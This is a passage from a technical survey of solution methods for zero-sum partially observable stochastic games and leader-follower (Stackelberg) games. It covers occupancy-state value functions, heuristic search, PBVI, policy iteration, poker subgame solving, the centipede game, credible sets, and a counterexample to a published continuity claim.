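The marginal $\mu^1$ gives the probability of each of player 1's private histories. The conditional part $c^1$ gives the probabilities of everything else once that history is fixed. In the hunter's game, $\mu^1$ puts 1/2 on each signal. If the hunter's signal is left, $c^1$ is:

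| | Guard's signal left | Guard's signal right |
|---|---|---|
| **Treasure left** | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| **Treasure right** | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

One can split the same occupancy state from the guard's side, into $\mu^2$ and $c^2$.

Player 1's earlier decision rules affect $\mu^1$ but not $c^1$. A private history contains the player's own actions, so conditioning on it cancels the probabilities with which the player chose them. So $c^1$ depends only on the starting belief and player 2's earlier rules.

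Wiggers and colleagues proved that the value is concave in $\mu^1$ if $c^1$ stays fixed, and convex in $\mu^2$ if $c^2$ stays fixed. To see why, fix a policy for player 2 for the rest of the game. Player 1 knows $h^1$ when acting, so player 1 can choose a best response for each history separately. Let $\nu(h^1)$ be what that response is worth. Player 1's total is then

$$\sum_{h^1} \mu^1(h^1)\, \nu(h^1),$$

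which is linear in $\mu^1$. Player 2 chooses the policy with the smallest total, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. Exchanging the players gives a maximum of linear functions, which is convex.

In the hunter's game, let $\lambda$ be the probability that the hunter's signal is left. With $c^1$ fixed, the value is

$$\min(0.075 + 0.35\lambda,\; 0.1275,\; 0.425 - 0.35\lambda).$$

The middle term belongs to a guard who follows her signal. The last belongs to a guard who always locks left on a left signal and also does so 7 times out of 17 on a right one. The first is its mirror image. Varying the guard's marginal instead gives a curve that bends the other way:

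| Probability of a left signal | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, varying the hunter's marginal | 0.075 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.075 |
| Value, varying the guard's marginal | 0.1455 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1455 |

The endpoints are the situations in which both players know one player's signal. The value falls from 0.1275 to 0.075 if the hunter's signal leaks to the guard, and rises to 0.1455 if the guard's signal leaks to the hunter. Concavity and convexity imply that, in general, a leak of a player's own history cannot help that player, and a leak of the opponent's history cannot hurt. This result does not cover news about the treasure itself, which changes both conditional parts. If both players learned where the treasure was, the guard would lock that door and the hunter would get nothing.

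### A limit on steepness

The theorem compares only occupancy states that share a conditional part, and $c^1$ changes as soon as player 2 changes an earlier decision rule. A planning algorithm meets new conditional parts all the time. Delage and colleagues therefore added a bound that holds between any two occupancy states. With $\ell - t$ steps left, the value changes by at most

$$\kappa_t\, \lVert \omega - \omega' \rVert_1, \qquad \kappa_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{\ell - t - 1}\bigr)\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}),$$

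where the norm adds up the absolute changes in probability.

For fixed policies, the return is an average of numbers that all lie in an interval of width $(1 + \gamma + \dots)(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$. Moving probability $x$ from some entries to others changes the average by at most $x$ times that width, and the move counts twice in the norm, which explains the factor 1/2. If no return changes by more than a given amount, neither does the max-min.

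This bound can be very loose. In the hunter's game $\kappa$ is 1/2, and moving $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 changes the occupancy state by 1 in this norm. The bound therefore allows the value to change by up to 0.5, but the value changes by only 0.0525.

The two results together give an upper bound everywhere. Suppose that an algorithm has stored several policies of player 2, each with the conditional part $c_k$ at which it found the policy and an upper estimate $\nu_k(h^1)$ of player 1's best responses there. Then

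$$V(\omega) \le \min_k \Bigl[\sum_{h^1} \mu^1(h^1)\,\nu_k(h^1) + \kappa_t\,\lVert \omega - \mu^1 c_k \rVert_1\Bigr].$$

The second term is a penalty for using the wrong conditional part. If the treasure is on the left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the penalty is 0.051, so the guard's old policy gives an upper bound of 0.1785 on the value. The corresponding lower bound is 0.0765, and the true value is still 0.1275.

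### Heuristic search with two private sides

Delage and colleagues built on these bounds the first heuristic search for general zero-sum POSGs with a proof of convergence. They first had to show that a Bellman equation holds:

$$V_t(\omega) = \max_{\delta^1} \min_{\delta^2} \bigl[R(\omega, \delta^1, \delta^2) + \gamma V_{t+1}(\omega')\bigr].$$

Wiggers and colleagues had assumed that past decision rules are public, so the players know the occupancy state $\omega$. Teammates can agree to share their rules, but rivals want to deceive each other. Delage and colleagues dropped the assumption and proved that the minimax theorem applies from any occupancy state onwards, even though neither player can observe it. The return is not linear in a player's step-by-step probabilities, so the proof uses probability distributions over complete deterministic policies, restricted to those that lead to $\omega$.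 It then swaps the maxima and minima of different steps until the value of the next step appears in the expression.

The penalties generally make the upper bound on $V$ non-convex, so choosing a decision rule by finding the bound's max-min would be intractable. The search instead bounds what player 1 can expect from using a rule $\delta^1$ now if player 2 responds with a policy for the rest of the game. Each stored policy of player 2 gives a bound that is linear in the probabilities of $\delta^1$. A linear program finds the rule that maximizes the smallest of these bounds. A mirror-image program does the same for player 2.

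The algorithm plays both optimistic rules forward to generate a sequence of occupancy states, then updates the bounds on the way back. It ends a trajectory when the gap between the bounds falls below a step-dependent tolerance, as in the search for one-sided games. Delage and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Their limit on the number of iterations depends on the number of small balls needed to cover the occupancy states at each step, and this number grows very rapidly with the horizon.

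### Convexity in the opponent's private occupancy states

Cunha and colleagues instead use the fact that an occupancy state is a weighted average of player 2's private occupancy states. As in the one-sided games, the value of a fixed policy of player 1 is linear in the weights, and player 1 maximizes over policies. The value is therefore convex in the distribution over player 2's private occupancy states.

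This resembles the convexity in $\mu^2$, but the values now depend on what player 2 knows instead of on the labels of her histories. Histories that leave her with the same private occupancy state have the same value, and an algorithm can reuse that value in other occupancy states.

The theorem has no content at the first step, as Cunha and colleagues concede and the door game showed. Two different starting beliefs are two different private occupancy states, and the convexity result applies only to different weightings of the same private occupancy states. In the hunter's game, the value is 0.1275 when the probability $p$ of a treasure on the left is 1/2, but 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, so the value is not convex in $p$.

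The difficulty persists after the first step. With $p = 0.6$, a guard who receives a left signal assigns probability 0.895 to the treasure being on the left, compared with 0.85 when $p = 0.5$. Her private occupancy states have changed, so the theorem again cannot be used to compare the two games.

Cunha and colleagues therefore regard the second half of their theorem as the stronger result. On the ordinary scale, where the coordinates are the probabilities of states and joint histories, the value is a maximum of concave functions:

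$$V(\omega) = \max_{\pi^1} \min_{\pi^2} \sum_{s,h} \omega(s,h)\, v^{\pi^1, \pi^2}(s,h),$$

where $\pi^2$ ranges over deterministic policies only. For a hunter who follows the signal, the guard has four such policies: always lock left, always lock right, follow her signal, or do the opposite. The hunter is sure of

$$\min\bigl(0.85(1-p),\; 0.85p,\; 0.1275,\; 0.7225\bigr).$$

This equals 0.1275 for every $p$ between 0.15 and 0.85. A guard who follows her signal caps the value at the same number over that range. The two old policies therefore determine the value exactly at $p = 0.6$, where the Lipschitz bounds only placed it between 0.0765 and 0.1785.

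The drawback is the number of deterministic policies that player 2 has in longer games. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, from November 2025, combines the two halves of the theorem and avoids listing complete replies. Leaving aside public observations, over which the formula averages, it is

$$V(\omega) = \max_{\Gamma} \sum_{h^2} \mu^2(h^2) \min_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \alpha\bigl(c^2(\cdot \mid h^2)\bigr).$$

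Each set $\Gamma$ stands for a policy of player 1, and each $\alpha$ in $\Gamma$ is a linear function for one way player 2 might continue. The minimum is now inside the sum because player 2 can choose separately for each history.

For the hunter who follows the signal, $\Gamma$ has only two functions, one for each side the guard can lock. If she locks left, the hunter wins when the treasure and the hunter's signal are both on the right. If she locks right, the hunter wins when both are on the left. A guard with a left signal assigns these events probabilities 0.1275 and 0.7225, so she locks left. The same two functions apply to any belief the guard might hold in a game with another $p$, a kind of transfer that convexity alone did not allow.

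### Optimal rules that make a bad policy

An algorithm could now compute $V$ backwards, record an optimal decision rule for each player at every occupancy state, and combine the rules in sequence into a policy. The value would be correct, but the policy might not be safe.

Matching pennies, played over two steps, already showed this. As a benchmark, Delage and colleagues also use a lopsided version in which player 1 gets 2 if both players say heads, 1 if both say tails and −1 if they differ. In equilibrium each player says heads with probability 2/5, and the value is 0.2.

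Once player 1 has used this rule at the first step, every guess by player 2 is optimal, including "always heads". But player 1 could switch to heads and win 2 every time, so "always heads" has an exploitability of 1.8.

The Bellman equation tests player 2's guess against only one occupancy state, the one that results if player 1 did as expected, but a safe policy also has to work for every other occupancy state player 1 could have produced. Teams don't have this problem because teammates have no reason to deviate.

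The search of Delage and colleagues recovers a safe policy by storing one with every bound. Suppose it has stored "guess heads" and "guess tails" as continuations for player 2. At the first step, player 1's linear program compares $3x - 1$ with $1 - 2x$, where $x$ is the probability of heads. The dual of this program puts weights 2/5 and 3/5 on the two continuations. Player 2 is safe if she draws between them with these probabilities at the start of the game, while player 1's choice is still open. In longer games, each stored continuation contains a decision rule and a further lottery over continuations, so player 2 draws again at every step. One can execute these lotteries directly or convert them into an ordinary policy. When the bounds at the start of the game are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the two players' stored policies form an equilibrium up to $\varepsilon$.

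*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* instead has each player plan over an "occupancy set", which contains every occupancy state consistent with the player's own past rules, whatever the opponent did. The value of a set is the worst case over its members, including rewards already collected. In matching pennies, player 2's set after the first step contains one occupancy state for each $x$ from 0 to 1. If she always guesses heads, she now loses 2 in the worst case, and her only optimal strategy is to guess heads with probability 2/5. Each player's set depends only on that player's own rules, and the two sets have exactly one occupancy state in common, the true one. The paper proves that this reformulation preserves the values, the equilibria and the limits on what each player knows.

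Planning over whole sets takes a lot of computation, so in practice the algorithm computes values at individual occupancy states. Its linear program selects player 1's actions together with the stored set $\Gamma$ to use afterward. The value it returns therefore corresponds to a specific continuation that player 1 can carry out.

### The same problem in poker programs

Poker programs such as DeepStack (2017), Libratus (2018) and ReBeL (2020) also divide a game into smaller ones. During play, they solve the rest of the hand from the current public situation. This requires a public belief, which is the probabilities of the players' private cards given the betting and the policies so far. Delage and colleagues explain that a solution that is optimal for the rest of the hand can be unsafe because, like "always heads", it may reward the opponent for having played differently earlier.

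Poker programs fix this by enlarging the smaller game. They add artificial choices for the opponent, called gadgets, that represent earlier deviations and what they would have been worth. A solution of the enlarged game cannot make those deviations profitable. The programs also have to track hands that a player would never hold under the expected policies, in case they occur. Solving each enlarged game to the end of the hand can take too long, so DeepStack and ReBeL look only a limited distance ahead and use a neural network to estimate the remaining values. The network has to learn the value of each private hand under some equilibrium, and these values can differ between equilibria. The vectors in Delage and colleagues' search do not have this ambiguity, because each records best responses to one particular policy.

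A 2023 method by Samuel Sokota and colleagues turns a zero-sum game into one over public beliefs by assuming that both players announce their policies. It adds a regularising term to the objective to make the solution unique. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* argues that the resulting policies can still be highly exploitable in the original game. Gradually removing the regularising term reduces exploitability in experiments, but nobody has proved that this leads to an equilibrium.

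### Planning at sampled points

The algorithm of November 2025 is a form of point-based value iteration (PBVI). It simulates one step ahead from a sample of private occupancy states and adds a new state if that state is far from those already in the sample, at most doubling the sample each time. It then uses the linear program to improve the value at the sampled states.

The guarantee depends on the largest distance $d$ from any private occupancy state that could arise to the nearest sampled one. If no reward is larger than $m$ in size, the exploitability of player 1's policy over $\ell$ steps is at most

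$$4md\,\bigl(1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots + \ell\gamma^{\ell-1}\bigr).$$

For an infinite horizon, this bound is twice the known error bound for the single-agent version of the algorithm. With rewards of at most 1, five steps and almost no discounting, the bound is about $60d$, so a guaranteed error of 0.1 requires $d$ to be at most 1/600. This is demanding, because two distributions can be as far as 2 apart.

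Two of the three variants tested also discard stored functions or sampled points to save time. The error from either kind of pruning alone can be controlled, but the algorithm may lose its guarantee if both are used.

### Improving one policy per player

PBVI does computation for occupancy states that may never matter. In *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (October 2026), Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye keep a single policy for each player and improve both together.

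Once player 1's policy is fixed, the maximum over $\Gamma$ disappears, and the policy's guaranteed value is linear in the distribution over player 2's private occupancy states. One policy therefore corresponds to one supporting plane of the value function, and the algorithm stores only that plane for each player. In each iteration, a forward pass follows the occupancy states that the two current policies produce. A backward pass then solves a linear program for each player at each of these states, assuming that the player's own later rules stay fixed and that the opponent plays a best response.

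The algorithm does not install the improved rule outright. It averages the new rule $\delta$ into the old average $\bar\delta$ and adds a little random play:

$$\bar\delta \leftarrow (1 - a_k)\,\bar\delta + a_k\,\delta, \qquad \text{then play } (1 - e_k)\,\bar\delta + e_k \times \text{uniform}.$$

In matching pennies, players who switched fully to best responses would cycle forever. Averaging dampens this cycle. A player has no reason to improve its rule for a private history with probability zero, so the random play keeps every private history possible.

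Escudie and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the set of equilibria with probability one if the step sizes $a_k$ have an infinite sum but their squares do not. The theorem also requires exact linear programs, enough exploration and some regularity conditions, and it gives no rate. The 2022 search has a stronger guarantee in this respect because it certifies an error when it stops. However, Escudie and colleagues' method provides a usable policy at every iteration, and its linear programs already contain most of what is needed to estimate that policy's exploitability.

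### What the solvers achieve

The baselines are the sequence-form linear program, familiar from Kuhn poker, and CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. CFR+ repeatedly goes through the whole game tree, and at each private history it shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. Its average policy approaches an equilibrium.

Delage and colleagues gave each method one hour and aimed for a gap between the two players' guarantees of 1% of the largest possible difference in returns. The table puts their results for Competitive Tiger next to those of the three PBVI variants, which had two hours:

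| Steps | Sequence form | CFR+ | HSVI | PBVI: values | PBVI: exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 18 s | 6 s | | |
| 3 | 48 s | 30 min | 3.8% gap | | |
| 4 | 14 min | no result | 4.8% gap | −0.03, −0.07, −0.05 | 0.03, 0.00, 0.03 |
| 5 | no result | no result | 53.3% gap | −0.06, −0.08, −0.10 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.02 |
| 7 | | | | −0.15, −0.17, −0.15 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.02 |
| 10 | | | | none, −0.29, −0.20 | not measured |

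Heuristic search did worse than the sequence form at every horizon the sequence form could finish. At five steps, only heuristic search produced a result, but its gap of 53% is too large for a good solution. This weak performance may be partly because the experiments used a Lipschitz constant twice as large as the theorem requires, which doubles every penalty. In games where many histories are equivalent, merging them lets the search go further. In a zero-sum version of a game about recycling robots, it reached a gap of about 11% at five steps, where both baselines ran out of time.

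PBVI is clearly better at long horizons, but its values call for some caution because the three variants differ by 0.04 at four steps. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* omits the sequence form from its comparison, although this exact method solved that game in 14 minutes in the earlier tests. In four-step matching pennies, the best variant, HSVI and CFR+ all have an exploitability of 0.01, which contradicts the paper's claim that some variant always significantly outperforms both HSVI and CFR+.

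Matching pennies is a useful check because its value is easy to compute. With $\ell$ steps there are $\ell - 1$ guesses, each worth 0.2, so the value is 0.6 for four steps and 1.8 for ten. The 2025 results match these values. Escudie and colleagues report 0.8 and 2.0, so they seem to count one more guess. Their times for this game are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The 2026 comparison leaves out Competitive Tiger but includes Adversarial Tiger. Times are apparently in seconds, with exploitability in brackets:

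| Steps | Value | Conservative policy iteration | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.56 | 0.2 (0.00) | 0.3 (0.00) | 5 (0.00) |
| 5 | −0.96 | 82 (0.05) | 141 (0.05) | 91 (0.05) |
| 7 | −1.36 | 248 (0.13) | 866 (0.10) | 459 (0.13) |
| 10 | −1.97 | 824 (0.24) | 956 (0.18) | 3,901 (0.30) |

HSVI took 500 seconds at three steps and did not finish at longer horizons. Conservative policy iteration is the fastest method from three steps on, but PBVI finds less exploitable policies at seven and ten steps. At ten steps, an exploitability of 0.24 is about an eighth of the value.

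CFR+ does much better here than in 2025, when it ran out of memory on this game at seven steps, because Escudie and colleagues let it work with groups of equivalent histories instead of the full game tree. Many of its earlier failures therefore came from how the experimenters represented the game rather than from a weakness in regret minimisation. Its running times also include the time spent measuring exploitability, which conservative policy iteration obtains with almost no extra computation.

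The exploitability figures are approximate and differ between papers. For seven-step Adversarial Tiger, the 2025 paper reports 0.00 for two of its PBVI variants, while the 2026 paper reports 0.10 for PBVI. So a difference of a few hundredths between two methods in the table is weak evidence that one is less exploitable.

PBVI and HSVI both ran out of time on the longest tests, which have 100 steps. In a zero-sum version of the broadcast game, conservative policy iteration took 1,920 seconds and reached an exploitability of 0.03, compared with 10,042 seconds and 0.2 for CFR+. In the recycling game, it took 4,180 seconds and reached an exploitability of 0.68, with a value of about 4.9, while CFR+ took three times as long and reached an exploitability of 2. Escudie and colleagues say that their computing time grows in proportion to the horizon, but in matching pennies it fell from 92 seconds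 at 10 steps to 15 seconds at 25 steps, then rose to 217 seconds at 50 steps.

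## Centipede and a matching game: commitment over many steps

The methods for the tiger problems work backwards from the last step, since the best way to continue does not depend on how the players got there. In leader-follower games with general rewards, this can give the wrong answer even if both players always see the state. The standard illustration is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In the version used by Dibangoye and colleagues, the players take turns, and the one who moves either takes, which ends the game, or continues:

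| State | Who moves | Leader's reward if the mover takes | Follower's reward if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | Leader | 1 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | Follower | 0 | 2 |
| $s_3$ | Leader | 3 | 1 |
| $s_4$ | Follower | 2 | 4 |

If the follower also continues at $s_4$, the game ends and she gets no more than 4, so we can assume she takes there.

Backward induction starts from that last choice. At $s_3$ the leader gets 3 from taking and 2 from continuing, so the leader takes. The follower can therefore expect only 1 from continuing at $s_2$, so she takes 2. That leaves the leader with 0 from continuing at $s_1$, so the leader takes 1 and the game ends after one move.

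A leader who commits to continuing at both $s_1$ and $s_3$ gets 2, because the follower now prefers waiting for 4 to taking 2 at once. The leader gets more by committing to randomize at $s_3$. If the leader continues there with probability $x$, the follower expects $4x + (1-x) = 1 + 3x$ from continuing at $s_2$, so she continues if $x$ is at least 1/3. The leader then expects $2x + 3(1-x) = 3 - x$. The best choice is $x = 1/3$, which makes the follower indifferent and gives the leader 8/3, or about 2.67.

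### A late decision that changes an early one

The leader's rule at $s_3$ divides the rewards there and determines whether the follower lets the game get that far. Backward induction accounts only for the division of rewards, because it treats arrival at $s_3$ as given.

Ignoring the second effect is harmless in team and zero-sum games. At $s_2$, a teammate would pick the larger of the leader's two possible rewards and an opponent would pick the smaller. Raising one of two numbers never lowers their maximum or minimum, so improving the leader's continuation at $s_3$ never makes the leader worse off at $s_2$. But in the centipede game, the follower compares her own rewards. Raising the leader's reward at $s_3$ from 2 to 3 lowers the follower's reward there from 4 to 1, so she leaves at $s_2$.

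Improving a policy one rule at a time fails for the same reason. Suppose the leader plans to take at both $s_1$ and $s_3$. If only the rule at $s_1$ changes, the follower takes at $s_2$ and the leader gets 0. If only the rule at $s_3$ changes, the outcome is the same because the game still ends at $s_1$. The leader gains only by changing both rules. Dibangoye and colleagues use this policy to show that a leader can be stuck at a payoff of 1 even if each local step uses the follower's correct long-term value.

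One can still work backwards if each node stores all the pairs of rewards that the leader can bring about, rather than a single number. Letchford's algorithm does this for turn-based games without chance events. At $s_3$ the pairs are the points on the line segment between (3, 1) and (2, 4). At $s_2$ the algorithm keeps those that give the follower at least 2, and the best of them for the leader is (8/3, 2).

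The best commitment is also time-inconsistent, since a leader who reached $s_3$ and could choose again would take. According to *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026), Simaan and Cruz responded to this problem with the "feedback" Stackelberg solution, which solves a separate one-step leader-follower game at each stage, from the last to the first. No leader wants to revise such a solution, but it gives only what a leader can achieve by committing to one step at a time, which in the centipede game is 1. The 2026 paper criticizes this solution because the follower's strategy is only locally optimal, and requires a globally optimal response instead.

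### A threat that needs a memory

In the centipede game the leader needs no memory, because the current state already shows that everyone has continued so far. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, give an example where memory is essential, which they credit to Vincent Conitzer. The game moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, where it stays, whatever the players do. Only the follower's action matters in state 1, and only the leader's matters in state 2:

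| State | Action | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follower plays Left | $-M$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | Follower plays Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Leader plays Up | 0 | $-M$ |
| 2 | Leader plays Down | 0 | 0 |

Here $M$ is large, $\varepsilon$ is small and positive, and the discount factor is close to 1.

If the leader's action in state 2 can depend only on the state, the follower's expected loss there is the same after Left as after Right, whatever the probability of Up. She therefore plays Left for the extra $\varepsilon$, and the leader loses $M$. A leader who remembers the follower's action can commit to playing Up after Left and Down after Right. The follower would then lose far more by playing Left than the $\varepsilon$ she gains, so she plays Right and the leader gets 0. The difference between the two leaders' payoffs is $M$, which can be arbitrarily large.

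A threat to play Up after Left with probability $\varepsilon/(\gamma M)$ is enough to make the follower indifferent, and she then breaks the tie in the leader's favour. With $M = 1000$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and almost no discounting, this probability is about one in a thousand. The leader never has to carry out the threat, because the follower never plays Left.

The leader needs memory here because the state does not record the follower's action, which the leader may want to punish. Hidden information is not the cause, since both players see the state throughout. If there were two copies of state 2, one for each action of the follower, the leader would not need memory.

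### When a stationary commitment is enough

A stationary policy chooses its action probabilities from the current state alone, ignoring the history and the step number. Stationary policies are useful for infinite horizons because they can be written down, whereas a general policy may have no finite description. Every discounted stochastic game with visible states has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. In the original version of *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Vorobeychik and Singh claimed the same for strong Stackelberg equilibria, but Conitzer's example refuted the claim. The corrected version labels the theorem "FALSE", though the publisher's abstract page still carries the old claim.

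Vorobeychik and Singh name two errors in their proof. It used backward induction, and it assumed that a single leader policy is optimal from every starting state. That assumption fails in the centipede game, where the best policy from $s_1$ continues at $s_3$ with probability 1/3, but the best policy from $s_3$ always takes.

Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, define a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium as a policy that does at least as well as every other stationary policy from each state. Under this definition, the centipede game has no equilibrium if the discount factor is close to 1. They also study fixed points of the stage-by-stage recursion, which their algorithms look for. The centipede game does have a fixed point, the backward-induction solution, which has value 1. They give examples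 in which only one of the two kinds of solution exists, or both exist and differ.

Stationary commitments are fully optimal in two familiar classes:

- In a team game, one can treat the pair of players as a single decision-maker who sees the state and chooses a joint action. That decision-maker has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and each player can follow its own half. Vorobeychik and Singh's proof requires both players to have the same discount factor.
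- In a zero-sum game, commitment does not change the value, and Shapley's 1953 result already supplies optimal stationary policies. Goktas and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, prove that recursive Stackelberg equilibria exist even in zero-sum games whose reward structure leaves them without a guaranteed Nash equilibrium.

Bucarey and colleagues add games in which the follower's best response to any stationary policy is myopic, meaning that she can consider only her next reward, for example because her actions don't affect the state. In such games their equilibrium and the fixed point coincide, and standard iterative algorithms find it. But they compare stationary policies only with each other. The matching game belongs to this class, and the leader loses $M$ in its stationary equilibrium, while a leader with memory loses nothing. The follower's response is myopic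 only because a stationary leader gives her no reason to look ahead.

Vorobeychik and Singh compute the best stationary policy in general with a mixed-integer program that multiplies the leader's probabilities by the players' future values. These products make the program hard to solve, so Vorobeychik and Singh also give a linear version that restricts the probabilities to a fixed set of values. If those values were multiples of 0.1, the solution for the centipede game would be $x = 0.4$, which yields 2.6 of the possible 2.67. Rounding the exact solution to the nearest allowed value would be a mistake, because it gives $x = 0.3$, which makes the follower take at $s_2$.

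### Credible sets

The approach of Dibangoye and colleagues also covers leaders with memory. Planning for a team can proceed from one occupancy state to the next because the planner chooses both players' rules. A leader chooses only one side's rules and cannot tell how the follower will respond, because her response depends on rules the leader has not yet chosen. They therefore consider every possible response until the leader's policy is complete.

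A credible set contains all the occupancy states that could have arisen under the leader's decision rules so far, one for each sequence of decision rules that the follower could have used. If $\tau(\omega, \delta^1, \delta^2)$ is the occupancy state that follows $\omega$ when the players use the rules $\delta^1$ and $\delta^2$, the next credible set is

$$T(c, \delta^1) = \{\tau(\omega, \delta^1, \delta^2) : \omega \in c,\ \delta^2 \text{ any rule of the follower}\}.$$

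Each occupancy state includes the players' histories, so it also determines their expected rewards so far, $\rho^1(\omega)$ for the leader and $\rho^2(\omega)$ for the follower. At the end of the game, the follower's best response is whichever policy led to the highest $\rho^2$. The leader's reward for a final credible set is therefore

$$R(c) = \max\Bigl\{\rho^1(\omega) : \omega \in c,\ \rho^2(\omega) = \max_{\omega' \in c} \rho^2(\omega')\Bigr\},$$

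where the outer maximum breaks ties in the leader's favour. The recursion is

$$V_t(c) = \max_{\delta^1} V_{t+1}\bigl(T(c, \delta^1)\bigr), \qquad V_\ell(c) = R(c).$$

Unlike the earlier Bellman equations, this one adds no reward before the end, because counting a reward earlier would mean assuming a particular response by the follower.

In the centipede game, a leader who continues at $s_1$ and continues at $s_3$ with probability $x$ ends up with a credible set that includes the following two outcomes, written as pairs of expected rewards:

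| $x$ | Follower takes at $s_2$ | Follower waits and takes at $s_4$ | Her best response | Leader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | Wait | 2 |
| 0.5 | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | Wait | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | (0, 2) | (2.67, 2) | Either | 2.67 |
| 0.33 | (0, 2) | (2.67, 1.99) | Take at $s_2$ | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | Take at $s_2$ | 0 |

Backward induction sets the rule at $s_3$ without taking the first outcome into account. The credible set keeps that outcome, so the recursion can account for the follower leaving in response to a greedy rule at $s_3$.

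The recursion is correct, but it saves little work by itself, so any substantial savings have to come from pruning and sampling. A credible set can contain as many occupancy states as the follower has sequences of rules, and two different leader policies rarely lead to the same set. If we expanded everything, we would end up comparing complete leader policies with complete follower policies, as in the full payoff matrix.

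### Pruning and the mixed-integer program

The pruning rule groups the occupancy states in a credible set by their belief about the current state. Within each group, it discards an occupancy state if another gives both players at least as much reward so far and one of them more. If several have the same rewards so far, it keeps at most one.

Dibangoye and colleagues prove that pruning at every step is harmless if the leader's rules depend only on the current state. In that case the pruning rule could be stricter, because two occupancy states with the same belief offer the follower the same prospects. She will never choose the one that has given her less so far, so the leader's rewards matter only for breaking ties.

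This stricter rule would be wrong for a leader with a memory. In the matching game, Left and Right both lead to state 2, with rewards so far of $(-M, \varepsilon)$ and $(0, 0)$. The stricter rule would discard the second pair, which is the outcome such a leader can enforce. The published rule keeps both, because neither beats the other. The paper defines its general reduction with pruned sets, but the proof for repeated pruning does not cover leaders with a memory. For them, the result is established only for unpruned sets.

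To find a good decision rule at a credible set, the algorithm picks one occupancy state $\omega$ from the set and looks for the rule that gives the leader the highest return there, provided the follower does not prefer any other occupancy state in the set. It repeats this for every $\omega$ and every stored way of continuing the game, and keeps the best result. This extends the method that solves one linear program per follower action. In the centipede game, the program for the outcome where the follower waits maximises $3 - x$ subject to $1 + 3x \ge 2$, and the program for the outcome where she takes at $s_2$ gives the leader 0.

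When more steps remain, the follower's return contains further maxima, because she chooses again at each later history. Binary variables record which action she chooses and which stored continuation follows. The leader's return must use the same choices, so the program stores linear functions in pairs, one for each player, and selects them together. The result is a mixed-integer linear program.

### Why the problem is hard

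Dibangoye and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a leader with a deterministic policy that depends only on the state can get at least a given reward. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every node exactly once.

Suppose a network has three nodes, and leaving them gives payoffs of 1, 4 and 16. The payoffs from three visits add up to 21 only if each node is visited once. With $n$ nodes, payoffs that are powers of $n + 1$ have the same effect.

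The game has to force the leader to collect exactly 21. The follower first accepts or refuses. If she refuses, the leader gets 20 and she gets 0. If she accepts, the leader walks through the network and collects the payments, while she gets 21 minus their sum. She refuses if the sum would exceed 21, and if it is below 21, the leader gets less than 21. The leader can therefore get 21 only by following a Hamiltonian path, so any method that decides whether the leader can get 21 also solves the Hamiltonian path problem.

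As in Letchford's knapsack game, the follower makes one early decision that depends on the total of everything the leader does later. The restriction to deterministic policies matters for this proof, because a leader who could randomise might reach an average of 21 by mixing routes worth more and less. Bucarey and colleagues credit *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, with a separate proof that does not use this restriction. It shows that finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a stochastic game is NP-hard for any positive discount factor that the players share.

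### Convexity does not give a recursion

Under the 2023 theorem of Cunha and colleagues, familiar from the one-sided games, the leader's optimal value is convex in the distribution over the follower's private occupancy states. This value is what a leader can get from a given occupancy state onwards by committing at that point. At $s_3$ in the centipede game, the follower has only one private occupancy state, so the theorem holds trivially, and the value is 3. That is correct for a leader who commits afresh at $s_3$, but a recursion that passed it back to $s_2$ would be backward induction and would end with a value of 1.

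A recursion also needs the follower's continuation value and the value she could have had by acting differently earlier. A credible set contains both, which are missing from the value function of Cunha and colleagues. Values at single occupancy states are enough in zero-sum and team games because the leader's value there also determines the follower's.

### Testing the claim of uniform continuity

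Dibangoye and colleagues claim that the leader's optimal value is uniformly continuous across credible sets, so any two sets that are close enough have nearly the same value. They measure closeness by the Hausdorff distance, which is at most $d$ if every occupancy state in either set is within $d$ of one in the other. The distance between two occupancy states is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.

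The paper's centipede game is a counterexample. If the leader lowers $x$ from 1/3 to 0.33, the occupancy state moves by at most 0.0067 under any follower policy, so the two final credible sets are at most 0.0067 apart. But the leader's reward drops from 2.67 to 0. Choosing $x$ closer to 1/3, but still below it, makes the distance as small as we like without shrinking the drop.

The proof goes wrong between two of its lemmas. The first correctly shows that if two credible sets are close, the follower's highest return is nearly the same in both, and here it is 2 in both. The second wrongly assumes that the occupancy states attaining this maximum are then also close. At $x = 1/3$, two occupancy states attain it, one for taking at $s_2$ and one for waiting. At $x = 0.33$, only the one for taking does. The two states have no outcome in common, so the distance between the sets of maximizing occupancy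 states is 2, the largest possible.

Several weaker statements survive:

- The follower's optimal return is uniformly continuous. So is the leader's value in zero-sum and team games, where it equals the follower's return up to sign.
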